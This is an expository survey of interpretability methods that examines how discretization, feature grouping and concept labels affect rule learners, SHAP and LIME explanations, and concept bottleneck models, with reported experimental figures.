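Threshold guessing, which McTavish and colleagues introduced, leaves the choice of cuts to a much larger model. They wanted to find optimal small decision trees, but a search over all 1,917 features of the FICO data is impractically slow. They therefore first fit a boosted ensemble, a model that adds up the outputs of many small trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. The procedure has four steps:

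1. Collect every threshold that any tree in the ensemble uses.
2. Rank the thresholds by how much they contribute to the ensemble's predictions, and remove the least important one.
3. Fit the ensemble again with the thresholds that remain.
4. Repeat the removal and refitting until accuracy on the training data falls, and keep the last set from before the fall.

A separate algorithm then searches for the best single tree that uses only the surviving thresholds. It minimizes the share of training errors plus a penalty $\lambda$ for each leaf, a leaf being an end point of the tree where it makes a prediction. McTavish and colleagues prove that the resulting tree $t^*$ satisfies

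$$\mathrm{err}(t^*) + \lambda H(t^*) \le \mathrm{err}(T) + \lambda H(t'),$$

where $\mathrm{err}$ is the share of training errors, $H$ is the number of leaves, $T$ is the original ensemble, and $t'$ is any single tree that makes the same predictions on the training data as the reduced ensemble. The guarantee is strong only if some fairly small tree can imitate the ensemble. With $\lambda = 0.001$, if the smallest imitation has 57 leaves and $t^*$ has 7, the small tree could make up to 5 percentage points more errors than the ensemble.

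On the recidivism data, the reference ensemble had 20 trees with up to seven splits each. The algorithm used the ensemble's thresholds, and it also used the ensemble's errors to end parts of the search early. In half a second, it found a seven-leaf tree that was right on 68.9 percent of test cases. In 35 seconds, it found a nine-leaf tree that was right on 69.6 percent. Across the seven datasets, guessing thresholds reduced training times by orders of magnitude with little change in accuracy. McTavish and colleagues warn that accuracy can suffer if the reference ensemble is poor.

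A tree with seven leaves has six splits, each comparing a raw column with a number. Once the tree is built, it can be applied without the ensemble, unlike the bank's "high-risk" feature, which requires running 200 trees for every applicant. So the small tree is as simple as it looks, if the thresholds count as part of it.

However, the number of leaves doesn't measure how hard the tree was to find. For the FICO data, the reference ensemble consisted of 40 trees with one split each, so at most 40 of the 1,917 thresholds could remain. Identifying a threshold takes 10.9 bits in the full set and at most 5.3 in the reduced one. The difference comes from fitting the ensemble to the labels. The result proves that a small, accurate tree exists, but not that a simple method would have found it. Because the ensemble and the tree were both fitted to the same labels, accuracy on the training data is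 weak evidence for the tree. Accuracy on test data is still a fair measure if the ensemble wasn't trained on that data.

### Rules learned from raw numbers and from intervals

Some rule learners don't need cuts in advance. RIPPER (1995) picks a threshold when it adds a condition to a rule, so the threshold can depend on the conditions already there. An optimal-tree search over all thresholds chooses every cut together with the whole tree, but McTavish and colleagues found this search too slow.

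*Efficient learning of large sets of locally optimal classification rules* (Huynh, Fürnkranz and Beck, 2023) shows that fixed cuts can lower accuracy. Their learner, LORD, looks for the best rule for each training example and requires numeric features to be divided into intervals first. To check that this didn't give LORD an unfair advantage, they also ran RIPPER on the same intervals. They made the cuts with FUSINTER, a supervised method that ran faster in their tests than Fayyad and Irani's. The table gives RIPPER's accuracy, in percent, without its optional optimization step.

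| Dataset | Raw numbers | Preset intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Forest cover type | 85.64 | 67.16 |
| Gas sensors, without time column | 92.55 | 72.22 |
| PUC-Rio | 98.29 | 90.17 |
| Wine | 93.82 | 86.11 |
| Bank | 89.38 | 89.73 |
| Adult | 83.65 | 84.04 |

Accuracy fell on 10 of the 13 datasets for which this version of RIPPER finished, and rose slightly on the other three. With the optimization step, it fell on 10 of 11. Huynh and colleagues also tested column generation, which builds a small set of rules by repeatedly adding the most useful new one. They report that it did worse with the preset intervals on five of seven datasets, although one of the five is a tie to four decimal places. The largest loss was 4.4 percentage points.

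The intervals still held some of the information that RIPPER lost. LORD reached 91.5 percent on the forest data with the same intervals, but it needed about 81,000 rules with an average of five conditions, while RIPPER had needed about 1,200 rules on the raw numbers. LORD is a different algorithm with different aims, so the intervals don't explain the whole gap in size. They probably explain part of it, because both learners treat intervals as categories here. A condition such as "elevation over 2,700 meters" might span six intervals, and a learner that can test for only one interval at a time would need six rules to replace it, so the coarser features would make the rule list longer.

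Choosing the cut points can also take longer than learning the rules. On the version of the gas-sensor data with the time column, Huynh and colleagues report that LORD took 56 seconds alone and 1,929 seconds with discretization included.

### Moving the cuts afterwards

*QCBA* (Kliegr, 2017) adjusts the boundaries of finished rules using the original numeric values. For example, one rule predicts a comfort level of 4 when the temperature is above 25 and at most 30 and the humidity is above 40 and at most 60. These boundaries come from an equal-width grid. QCBA first moves them to values that occur in the data, which narrows the humidity range to between 42 and 58 and raises the lower temperature limit to 26. It then trims the edges, raising the lower temperature limit again to exclude an observation there that has a different comfort level. Finally, it tries to extend each range one observed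 value at a time and keeps an extension if the share of correct predictions among the cases the rule covers does not fall.

The extended rules cover more cases, so QCBA deletes other rules that are no longer needed. Kliegr applied QCBA to the output of three rule learners on 22 datasets. The models typically shrank by about half and classified better on most datasets. This suggests that many of the original rules existed only because the grid was in the wrong place. But QCBA also removes redundant conditions and rules in ways that don't depend on the new boundaries, so the grid can't explain the whole reduction.

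The new boundaries also take more information to specify, which the number of rules doesn't reflect. Choosing one of five fixed intervals takes 2.3 bits. Choosing a range that can start and end at any of 50 observed values takes about 10.3 bits, more than four times as many. A model with half as many rules could therefore have a longer full description than the original, even though it is more accurate and looks simpler.

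### A different number of intervals for each column

Researchers can also keep preset cuts but choose their number separately for each column. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (Krishnamoorthy, 2026) does this with IAIML, a method that finds combinations of intervals and weights them in a linear classifier. For each column, IAIML tries 2, 3, 5, 7, 10 and 15 equal-frequency intervals in turn, and stops when the next number would increase the information gain by less than a set fraction.

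The paper's most direct comparison doesn't support the claim in its abstract that adaptive discretization contributes to performance. Krishnamoorthy measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Averaged over 40 datasets, AUC was 0.8458 with seven intervals for every column and 0.8449 with adaptive numbers of intervals. Both versions had about 49 components. An adaptive version with a looser filter on combinations reached 0.8500, but it had 67 components, and the paper includes no fixed-interval version with the same filter for comparison.

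Changing how the method chose columns for its paired features made a much larger difference. Krishnamoorthy scored pairs of columns by how much more information they give about the label together than separately, which one-column methods miss in the example of income and debt. When the method instead chose columns by their individual information gain, the average AUC fell from 0.902 to 0.853. IAIML can also use pairs to set the number of intervals. For a column with a strong partner, it takes the smallest number that achieves at least 85 percent of the best score for the column or the pair. This brings the choice of cuts closer to the choice of rules, but the method still fixes all the cuts before it looks for combinations.

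Krishnamoorthy reports that one version of IAIML has 120 components on average, compared with 3,273 for an explainable boosting machine, a model that sums values from lookup tables for single columns and pairs of columns. But the two totals measure different things. Every interval in a lookup table adds a cell to the boosting machine's total, whereas IAIML's total includes selected combinations, columns and pair terms but no cut points. Krishnamoorthy calls the count a proxy and says a measure of description length would improve the comparison.

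### Round numbers that readers already know

There is a good case for fixing cuts in advance if the cuts are familiar. Malioutov and Meel (2018), in *MLIC*, acknowledge that using every value in the data as a threshold would preserve the original column, but think this detail is usually unnecessary. They suggest five-year age groups, for example, and expect a few such thresholds to reduce accuracy little or not at all while making the rules easier to understand. Readers can remember "over 65" and compare it with other rules they know, which would be hard to do with "over 63.5".

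The evidence on accuracy is mixed. With intervals instead of raw numbers, RIPPER did about as well on the adult and bank data but much worse on the forest and gas-sensor data. On the recidivism data, Angelino and colleagues found no significant differences in accuracy between CORELS and eight other learning algorithms, all of which used the same preset bands. None of them had access to exact ages, so the comparison provides little evidence of how much the bands reduce accuracy. Malioutov and Meel's experiments used ten thresholds per column, placed at the 10th percentile, the 20th and so on. These thresholds are coarse but not necessarily familiar, so the experiments don't test the claim that familiar thresholds help readers.

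Familiar age limits such as 18 or 65 add almost nothing to the length of an explanation, even when definitions are counted, because they have a meaning in law and everyday life that doesn't depend on the dataset. If researchers also choose these limits before they look at the labels, the cut points can't have been fitted to the labels. A rule about people over 65 is then about as simple as it looks, while a rule about people over 63.5 may use a cut point found by searching through every age in the data.

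## Binning, grouping and segmentation in feature-importance scores

A rule list shows its cut points, but many other explanations give each feature a single number for how much it contributed to one prediction. An applicant may learn that income contributed most to a refusal and age fifth most, without learning whether "age" meant a number of years or one of two bands, a choice that can change the score.

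### Shapley values for two features

The best-known scores are Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the players who took part. For a model, the features are the players. If $N$ is the set of features, the score of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\big(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big).$$

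Here $v(S)$ is the model's average output when the features in $S$ keep the applicant's values and the remaining features take other people's values. The formula amounts to adding the features one at a time in every possible order and averaging the change in output when feature $i$ is added.

Suppose a model's average predicted risk of default is 20 percent. With only the applicant's income filled in, the predicted risk is 30 percent. With only the debt it is 24 percent, and with both it is 44 percent. If income comes first, it adds 10 points and debt adds 14. If debt comes first, it adds 4 points and income adds 20. Averaged over the two orders, income scores 15 and debt scores 9, which add up to the 24-point difference between this applicant's predicted risk and the average.

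*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), by Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, introduced SHAP, a widely used method for computing such scores. It proves that only Shapley values satisfy three conditions: the scores add up to the prediction, an absent feature scores zero, and a feature's score does not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before. But the theorem holds "for a given simplified input mapping", so someone must first decide what the features are. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the theorem also leaves the choice of $v$ open.

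### One debt column or two

Under the rule "refuse if income is under 20,000 and debt is over 5,000", an applicant who earns 18,000 and owes 6,000 is refused. When this applicant is compared with someone who has a high income and no debt, income and debt each score 1/2, because the refusal depends on both values.

Now suppose the bank records debt in two columns, with 3,000 on a credit card and 3,000 on a car loan, and the model adds them up. It refuses the same people as before, but the refusal now depends on three values, so each column scores 1/3. This raises debt's share to 2/3 and lowers income's to 1/3. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (2026) treats the same arithmetic as a way to cheat. If Shapley values determine each data supplier's payment, a supplier can raise their share from 1/2 to 2/3 by registering under two names.

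Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel (2021), in *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models*, prove that smooth one-to-one recodings, such as replacing income with its logarithm, leave the scores unchanged. One-hot encoding, which replaces a category with several yes-or-no columns, does affect the scores because it adds players. People often add up the columns' scores to get a score for the category, but Amoukou and colleagues show that this sum is generally wrong. In their simulations it often had a different sign from the category's true score. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) also calls this practice a "common misconception". The columns should instead enter and leave the calculation together, as one player. Treating the two debt columns this way restores the scores of 1/2 for debt and 1/2 for income.

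### Age in twelve bins

*SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, 2025) measured how such choices affect SHAP on two sets of 2018 US census data from Virginia. One classifier used 8 features to predict whether each of 46,144 people earned more than $50,000. The other used 16 features to predict whether each of 25,524 people had public health insurance. Both were boosted tree ensembles.

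In the explanation for one person in the income data, age had a weight of 0.99 and ranked first. Hwang and colleagues then divided the range of ages into 12 equal-width bins and replaced each age with the median age in its bin, without changing the classifier or the explainer. Age's weight fell to 0.37 and its rank to fifth.

In one invented example, Ann is a 30-year-old applicant in a dataset where everyone else is 40 or 50. Her age is unusually low, so swapping it for someone else's can change the prediction a lot. If the dataset records age only as "under 50" or "50 and above", Ann looks like most of the others and the swap changes the prediction little.

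In a larger set of experiments, Hwang and colleagues trained a new classifier on each version of the data. With 5 or 10 bins, age moved by as much as 20 places in some people's rankings. Where age had ranked first, it often dropped by three to five places. The income data have only eight features, so a shift of 20 places is possible only if the ranking treats each yes-or-no column as a separate feature. Part of the drop may be correct, because the classifier also changed, and a model that receives only coarse age bands can make less use of age.

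### Bins chosen to hide a protected feature

Hwang and colleagues also searched for bins that make age look unimportant. They imagine a vendor who wants to use age in decisions without an auditor noticing. The auditor can run the model and compute SHAP scores, but sees only data the vendor has already prepared.

To choose the bins, they used Bayesian optimization, a search method that uses the results of earlier trials to decide what to try next. Over 300 trials, the search looked for boundaries between ages 17 and 94 that would push age as far down the ranking as possible. The bins had to match the fidelity of equal-width bins, meaning the share of people for whom the SHAP weights add up to the outcome the model originally predicted.

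The bins from the search mostly hid age better than equal-width bins did. As the number of bins grew and the search became harder, they lowered age's average rank by less, relative to using exact ages. With two bins, fidelity was 88.6 percent on the income data and 94.4 percent on the insurance data, so about one explanation in nine on the income data added up to the wrong outcome. With seven bins, fidelity was 94.6 and 97.4 percent. Fidelity is a lenient measure because it checks only the predicted outcome. If binning changed someone's predicted chance of a high income from 45 to 10 percent, the explanation would still count as faithful.

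When Hwang and colleagues merged the White and Black categories in the insurance data, the importance of race fell close to zero, with a fidelity of 98 percent. They suspect that being White is a strong signal by itself and that merging dilutes it. But they computed the importance of race by adding up the scores of its yes-or-no columns, so part of the change may come from having fewer columns. It is also not entirely clear whether the classifier stayed fixed. They describe it as fixed in their experiments, but in their formal definition of the attack, the classifier always trains on the transformed feature.

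Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only a few predefined racial groupings, because trying every grouping is infeasible when a feature has many categories. They also studied age and race separately, although protected features can interact. They offer no technical defense but recommend that audits cover how the data were prepared.

### How far ordinary bins move a score

SHAP usually estimates its scores from random samples, so two runs can give different scores. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) tests whether binning changes the scores by more than this random variation. Patel trained a random forest of 200 trees on US census data from 1994. Keeping the model fixed, Patel then replaced each age with the midpoint of its bin, using 3, 5 or 10 bins, and compared the explanations for 120 people.

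In Patel's tests, binning age typically changed its score by 2.4 to 59 times as much as simply rerunning SHAP did. The largest changes came from using three equal-width bins, which replaced every age under about 41 with 29. Even then, the typical change was about 5 percent of the total size of all the scores, and the model's predicted class changed for only 5.8 percent of people. The feature rankings hardly changed either. The median rank correlation between the old and new rankings was never below 0.979, and the top three features typically stayed the same.

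A fall from first place to fifth is therefore probably unusual when nobody has chosen the bins to produce it. However, the two studies are hard to compare directly. Patel counted each category as one feature, so the rankings had only 12 places. Patel also tested only one feature of one dataset, with one type of model.

### Words, patches and quartiles in LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, made the choice of features an explicit step in their method, LIME. It first divides an input into parts that a person can recognize, which they call an interpretable representation. For text, the parts are words. For images, they are patches of similar neighboring pixels, and for tables, LIME by default uses quartile bins, each holding a quarter of the data. The method then has three steps:

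1. Switch off random parts of the input and run the model on each altered version.
2. Give more weight to the versions that are most like the original.
3. Fit a linear model that predicts the output from which parts are on, using at most $K$ nonzero weights.

The limit $K$ controls the length of the statement but not the complexity of the translation. A list of ten weighted patches has length ten whether the patch edges follow the outline of a dog or cut through its face. The vocabulary also limits what an explanation can express. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". No list of patches can explain this, because the sepia tone belongs to the whole photograph.

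*Interpretable representations in explainable AI* (Sokol and Flach, 2024) examines these choices for each kind of data. Splitting text into single words discards word order. In "not good", for example, "good" would get its own weight, whereas a vocabulary that includes word pairs could give one weight to the whole phrase. Words can be deleted from a text, but an image classifier needs a value for every pixel, so LIME has to cover a patch of the image with a colour, and the result depends on which colour is used.

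Sokol and Flach give the example of a photograph of a husky in snow, which a network classified as "Eskimo dog" with a probability of 84 percent. They divided the photograph into 11 patches and covered ten of them. When they filled each covered patch with its own average color, the probability was still 78 percent. It was 56 percent with a different random color for each patch and 15 percent with black. The ten patches therefore seem to account for 6 points of the probability with average colors and 69 points with black, although only the fill color changed.

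Filling each patch with its average color leaves a blurred mosaic in which the dog is still recognizable. In tests on many photographs divided into 5 to 40 patches, this method hid less information than any other coloring. The gap grew with the number of patches, because smaller patches are more uniform to begin with. Dividing a photograph into more patches therefore made this way of switching a patch off less effective.

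Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies using photographs in which only the wolves had snow behind them. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 12 of 27 graduate students mentioned snow as a possible cue, and 25 did afterwards. Sokol and Flach object that a patch of snow filled with its average color still looks like snow, so LIME may not register its removal. The explanations did lead students to the right answer here, but LIME could understate the role of snow in a model that wasn't designed to rely on it.

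For tabular data, LIME records only whether a value falls in the same bin as the value being explained, so it merges all the other bins. Suppose the predicted risk of default is 30 percent in the youngest quarter of applicants, 20 percent in the second, 10 percent in the third and 20 percent in the oldest. For someone in the second quarter, the average risk in the other three bins is also 20 percent. If LIME samples those bins equally and nothing else varies, age gets a weight of zero, although the risk in the youngest quarter is three times that in the third.

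Sokol and Flach show that the weights also depend on how many sampled points fall in each bin, so someone could change an explanation by changing the sample. They recommend supervised cut points instead of quartiles. On Boston house-price data, a decision tree with 80 regions separated prices better than quartile bins with 441.

The usual measure of LIME's accuracy doesn't reveal these problems. In Patel's experiment, LIME's linear model reproduced about 54 percent of the variation in the forest's output near each person with raw numbers, and 62 percent with the default quartile bins. The bins made the explanation look more accurate even though they removed distinctions between ages that the forest could use.

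### Whether a coarser feature asks a different question

One reply to these findings is that an age band and an exact age raise different questions, so their scores ought to differ. Patel's algebra supports this. Let $f$ be the fixed model, $x$ the person, $B$ the comparison group, and $q$ the function that replaces each age with the midpoint of its bin. For KernelSHAP, a common version of SHAP,

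$$\mathrm{KernelSHAP}(f \circ q,\, x,\, B) = \mathrm{KernelSHAP}(f,\, q(x),\, q(B)).$$

After ages are binned, a person's feature-importance score correctly explains the original model's prediction for someone of a slightly different age, compared with a group whose ages have also shifted.

The reply holds when the coarse feature is what someone wants to know about. If a bank's model receives only age bands, the band's score covers all the age information the model receives. *Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a fraud detector that checks whether a login comes from an unexpected location, a foreign internet address or a VPN (a service that conceals a user's location). A single score for all three would help an investigator decide whether to examine logins, and separate scores would show which signal to examine first. The paper advises grouping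 features only when the group is "a real semantic or operational unit". It also warns against comparing scores across groupings, so a vendor could not cite a drop from first place to fifth after binning as evidence that the model relies less on age.

A band's score is misleading when a chart labels it "age" but the model uses exact ages, because applicants want to know about the model that made the decision. Suppose that, all else equal, a model predicts a 40 percent risk of default at age 30 and 20 percent at 40. If the explanation treats everyone under 50 as 40, and nearly all applicants are under 50, age will score close to zero for a 30-year-old, even though being 30 instead of 40 doubled that applicant's predicted risk. Anyone who can run the model on raw data can check for this by changing the age within the band. If the prediction changes, the band's score omits part of the effect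 of age.

One-hot encoding can make a short ranking overstate or understate a feature's importance. Hwang and colleagues note that being a non-smoker may count twice, once because "smoker: no" is true and once because "smoker: yes" is false. A categorical feature split into eight columns may be missing from the top five even if it would rank first as a single feature.

*Shapley Sets* (2023) proposes grouping features that interact in the model and giving each group one score. In the refusal rule, income, card debt and car loan all interact, so together they score 1, however many columns the bank uses for debt. This removes the arbitrary split between income and debt, but the score no longer shows how much either of them mattered. In a large ensemble of trees, most features may interact, and the method could put all of them in one group. The ranking would then have a single entry, whose score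 would only restate how far the prediction was from the average.

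## Concept scores that carry more than the concept's name

Each feature in a concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a number that a network computes, which is harder to check than whether a person's age falls in a band. Its name, such as "yellow belly", describes what the network's designers wanted it to measure. If the number also contains other clues to a bird's species, the CBM can appear to identify the bird from a few visible traits when its concept scores already encode the species.

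### Training the two halves of a bottleneck

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived an older design and gave it its current name. They take an ordinary network, resize one layer so that it has one unit per concept, and train those units to match human labels for the concepts. With $g$ for the part that computes the concept scores and $f$ for the label predictor, the prediction for an image $x$ is

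$$\hat{y} = f(g(x)).$$

A user who disagrees with a concept score can replace it and see how the prediction changes. Koh and colleagues tested this on knee x-rays with a model that uses ten concepts, such as bone spurs, to grade arthritis on a four-level scale. Correcting two concepts per x-ray reduced the typical error from over 0.4 grades to about 0.3.

"Concept Bottleneck Models" compares three ways of training the two halves. In independent training, $f$ learns from the true concept labels and receives scores from $g$ only when the model is in use. In sequential training, $g$ learns first, and $f$ then learns from its scores. Joint training fits both at once by minimizing the error on the label plus $\lambda$ times the error on the concepts. On a task with 200 species of birds, independent and sequential training each gave about 76 percent accuracy, joint training gave 80 percent, and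 a standard network without concept labels gave 82.5 percent.

Joint training has an advantage because errors on the label can change the concept scores. If moving a score away from its concept helps to identify the species, training will move it unless $\lambda$ is large enough. This happened in one x-ray model with $\lambda = 0.01$. Replacing its scores with the true concept values made its predictions slightly worse, so its label predictor had learned to use the scores as something other than measures of the concepts.

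### One set of concept labels per species

The bird photographs come from a dataset called CUB, which has 11,788 images and 312 yes-or-no attributes. A single crowdworker labeled each photograph, and workers disagreed about words. Some called a belly red where others called it rufous, a reddish brown. Koh and colleagues therefore gave all photographs of a species the same labels, decided by majority. For example, if workers had marked black wings in more than half of the crow photographs, every crow photograph received that label. The researchers then kept only the 112 attributes that at least ten species had after this change.

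Every photograph of a species now has the same 112 answers, even if the bird's wings are hidden or the females look different from the males. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* that no two species have the same set of answers. A model that recognizes the species by any means could look up the answers in a table with 200 rows and get every concept right without checking the photograph for any of them. The 112 answers contain no more information about a photograph than its species label, which takes 7.6 bits for 200 species.

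Saralajew and colleagues compared these labels with what the workers had marked in each photograph. The two agreed on only about 82 percent of the answers, and on 84 percent of those where the worker was most certain. Yet the concept scores of Koh and colleagues matched the species-level labels about 97 percent of the time. A model that scored only what each photograph shows should match them less often. Some of the disagreements are the workers' mistakes, so an accurate model could match more than 82 percent of the labels, but it could reach 97 percent only if most of the disagreements were mistakes.

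The workers' answers also predict the species poorly. When Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers on these answers, the best identified 37.5 percent of the birds correctly, about half the accuracy of common CBMs. They treat this figure as a rough reference, not an upper limit, because an image model can pick up shades of color that a yes-or-no answer omits.

To find out where the rest of the accuracy comes from, they limited how much of the image each concept score could depend on. When the scores could depend on the whole bird, a simple classifier identified 72 percent of the birds from them. This fell to 43 percent when each score was limited to a single patch 33 pixels wide, in images 224 pixels wide. With patches 9 pixels wide it was 16 percent, although patches that small also miss shapes and patterns that belong to the concepts.

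Even with small patches, a score often came from the wrong part of the bird. For concepts about the head, the patch that determined the score was near the head in 80 percent of cases. For concepts about the body, it was near the body in only 18 percent, because the network often used the head instead. A bird's head is a good clue to its species and so, when the labels are set by species, to every concept. Training on the workers' labels for each photograph changed the figures to 59 percent for the head and 46 percent for the body.

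### What a score of 0.83 can contain

Leakage is information about the label that a concept score carries beyond the meaning of the concept's name. Suppose a network tends to score goldfinches 0.83 for "yellow belly" and yellow warblers 0.91. Both scores indicate a yellow belly, but a label predictor trained on them can still separate the two species by placing a boundary at 0.87. The explanation would list "yellow belly" as a reason for predicting "goldfinch", which sounds sensible, but having a yellow belly is not why the model predicted goldfinch rather than warbler.

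Researchers call scores like these "soft" and scores rounded to yes or no "hard". A hard score carries at most one bit. A soft score from 0 to 1 with two decimal places has 101 possible values, so it can carry up to 6.7 bits. Identifying one of 200 equally likely species takes about 7.6 bits.

Researchers demonstrated the problem soon after the design became popular. According to Saralajew and colleagues, *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Andrei Margeloiu and colleagues, 2021) found that jointly trained CBMs encode information about the label beyond the concepts. Anita Mahinpei and colleagues (2021) and Marton Havasi and colleagues (2022) showed that soft scores can carry information that hard scores lack. In one synthetic test, the concepts were deliberately irrelevant to the label. A classifier still did well with soft scores, but with hard scores its accuracy fell to about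 50 percent, no better than guessing between two classes.

Hard concept scores, which are rounded to yes or no, can leak too. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) describes rounding as a way to prevent leakage, but *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) cites Mahinpei's finding that rounding only reduces it. Although each yes-or-no score can carry little extra information, 112 of them together can carry a lot.

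The audit by Saralajew and colleagues shows how much depends on the concept labels. They trained a CBM and a concept embedding model (CEM). The CEM gives its label predictor a learned vector of 16 numbers for each concept instead of one score. They then fitted simple classifiers to the concept scores alone. The table gives species accuracy in percent.

| Model and concept labels | Model's own prediction | From soft scores | From hard scores |
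|---|---|---|---|
| CBM, one set per species | 72.6 | 69.0 | 68.5 |
| CEM, one set per species | 76.9 | 69.7 | 69.5 |
| CBM, separate for each photograph | 58.2 | 57.2 | 52.1 |
| CEM, separate for each photograph | 67.5 | 52.2 | 38.8 |

With species-level labels, rounding the concept scores lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point. The rounded scores already identify the species, so the decimals can add little, and the small drop doesn't rule out leakage. With labels for each photograph, rounding lowers accuracy by 5 points for the CBM and 13 for the CEM.

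The CEM also predicts species better than is possible from its scores alone, by 7 points with one kind of label and 15 with the other. The extra information is in the vectors, which an explanation made of concept scores doesn't show. When Saralajew and colleagues blurred the part of the bird that a concept refers to, the CEM's score for that concept fell by only 0.034 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, but the predicted species changed in 19 percent of cases.

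### Leakage in numbers

Makonnen and colleagues define leakage as the information that the predicted scores $\hat{c}$ give about the label $y$ when the true concepts $c$ are already known:

$$I(y; \hat{c} \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat{c}, c).$$

Here $H$ is entropy, the average uncertainty about the label. The leakage is estimated by training one classifier on the true concepts and another on the true concepts plus the scores, then comparing how much probability each gives to the correct label. If the first typically gives it a probability of 1/4 and the second 1/2, the scores leak one bit.

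On synthetic data with a known amount of leakage, the measure's estimates generally rose and fell with the true amount. Some estimates were negative, which is impossible for the true quantity and shows how much the result depends on the two classifiers. Boosted trees gave the most stable estimates.

This measure cannot detect leakage on the bird data with species-level labels. With these labels, the true concepts determine the species exactly, so $H(y \mid c)$ is zero and the scores cannot add information about the species, even if the network recognizes only species and none of the concepts.

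Two other measures assess concepts individually or in pairs. Concept-task leakage is how much more information a concept's score gives about the label than its true value does, averaged over all the concepts. Interconcept leakage is how much more information two concepts' scores give about each other than their true values do, averaged over all pairs. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) calculated both on a synthetic task in which models sort pictures of fictional robots into "Glorps" and "Drents". The researchers wrote the rule that decides a robot's type, so they know which body parts matter.

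| Model | What the label predictor uses | Concept-task leakage | Interconcept leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | Concept values | 0.0523 | 0.0124 |
| CEM | A learned vector per concept | 0.0982 | 0.0240 |
| ProbCBM | A probability distribution per concept | 0.1084 | 0.0414 |
| ECBM | The image, until someone corrects a concept | 0.0017 | 0.0000 |

These values come from a single training run, so small differences between them mean little. The ECBM (energy-based CBM) appears almost free of leakage, but Skirzyński and colleagues warn that this is because it predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts. The prediction therefore doesn't rely on extra information in the concept scores, and the scores don't explain it.

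A leakage value above zero can also mislead, because the label predictor may not use the leaked information. Skirzyński and colleagues tested this by replacing some of a model's concept scores with those scores rounded to yes or no. Rounding doesn't change the model's answers about the robot, so accuracy should stay the same if the label predictor uses only those answers. The standard CBM, whose label predictor had learned from true yes-or-no values, lost no accuracy on the concepts used in the table. The CEM lost 18 percentage points on the robots whose scores were replaced.

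### Concepts labeled by other models

Concept labels are expensive, so many researchers get them from models that connect images with text, such as CLIP, which scores how well a picture matches a phrase. Skirzyński and colleagues trained a CBM on CLIP's labels for the robots' body parts, and it classified 71.9 percent of the robots correctly. When they replaced the values of all the concepts the CBM was uncertain about with the true values, accuracy fell to 53.6 percent. When the CBM was trained on accurate labels for the same concepts, such corrections raised accuracy from 77.6 to 85.7 percent.

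Rounding the CLIP-trained model's own scores lowered accuracy by 11 percentage points on the affected robots, compared with 15 points for supplying the true values. The researchers conclude that the model relied on leakage. But part of the drop could have another cause, because their procedure replaces each score with an unusually high or low one, which the label predictor may handle badly even if the original score leaked nothing.

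The same thing happened with real photographs of 25 bird species. A CBM trained on human labels for each photograph was right 39.6 percent of the time, and 70.6 percent after the researchers corrected every concept. A CBM trained on CLIP's scores fell from 84.8 percent to 44.5 percent after the same correction. Someone comparing only the initial accuracies would choose the CLIP-trained model, even though its concepts mean less. These figures also come from one run.

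*If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) compares human and automatic labels on three datasets, using the same list of concepts for every model. The tasks were to find a red pill among computer-drawn shapes, predict the gender recorded for a celebrity from 39 other attributes, and identify birds. The table compares a CBM trained on the datasets' own concept labels with one trained on CLIP's scores. Label performance is an F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect model. Concept performance is AUC, the chance that an image with the concept scores higher than one without it.

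| Task | Label F1, dataset's labels | Concept AUC, dataset's labels | Label F1, CLIP | Concept AUC, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.31 |
| Celebrities | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.41 |
| Birds | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.25 |

The CLIP-trained model predicts labels about as well as the other model, although its concept scores are much worse. The exact AUC values are hard to interpret, because chance is normally 0.5 and a value of 0.25 would mean that birds without the trait tend to score higher than birds with it. But the large gap between the models fits what Debole and colleagues found when they checked the automatic labels directly. On the shapes, only about a third of the concepts that CLIP marked as present were there.

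To measure leakage, they also ranked the true concepts by how strongly each correlates with the label, and trained simple classifiers on the weakest concept, then the weakest two, and so on. Their leakage score is the average advantage of classifiers that use predicted concepts over classifiers that use true ones, scaled so that the maximum is 1. On the celebrity data, the score was 0.41 for the CBM with human labels and 0.99 for a CBM trained on yes-or-no answers from LLaVA, a language model that reads images. However, the prompts to LLaVA also named each training image's class.

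As with the ECBM, a low leakage score can be a bad sign. One model scored only 0.06 on the shapes because its concepts contained little information of any kind. Its label F1 was 0.52, close to guessing.

### Hard scores, side channels and concept trees

Rounding the scores is the simplest remedy, and its cost depends on how much the model relied on the decimals. Another option, which Havasi and colleagues proposed, is to treat each score as a probability, draw many random sets of yes-or-no answers, and average the resulting predictions. For one concept with score $p$, the average approaches

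$$p\,f(1) + (1-p)\,f(0).$$

The prediction therefore always lies between the one for "yes" and the one for "no". A score of 0.83 can express doubt about the yellow belly, but the label predictor can't treat it as a code for goldfinches. Neither method helps if the network identifies the species first and fills in the concepts from it. Preventing that requires better concept labels, and probably limits on which parts of the image each score can use. When Saralajew and colleagues imposed such limits and trained on labels for each photograph, a classifier could identify only 25 percent of the birds from the soft scores.

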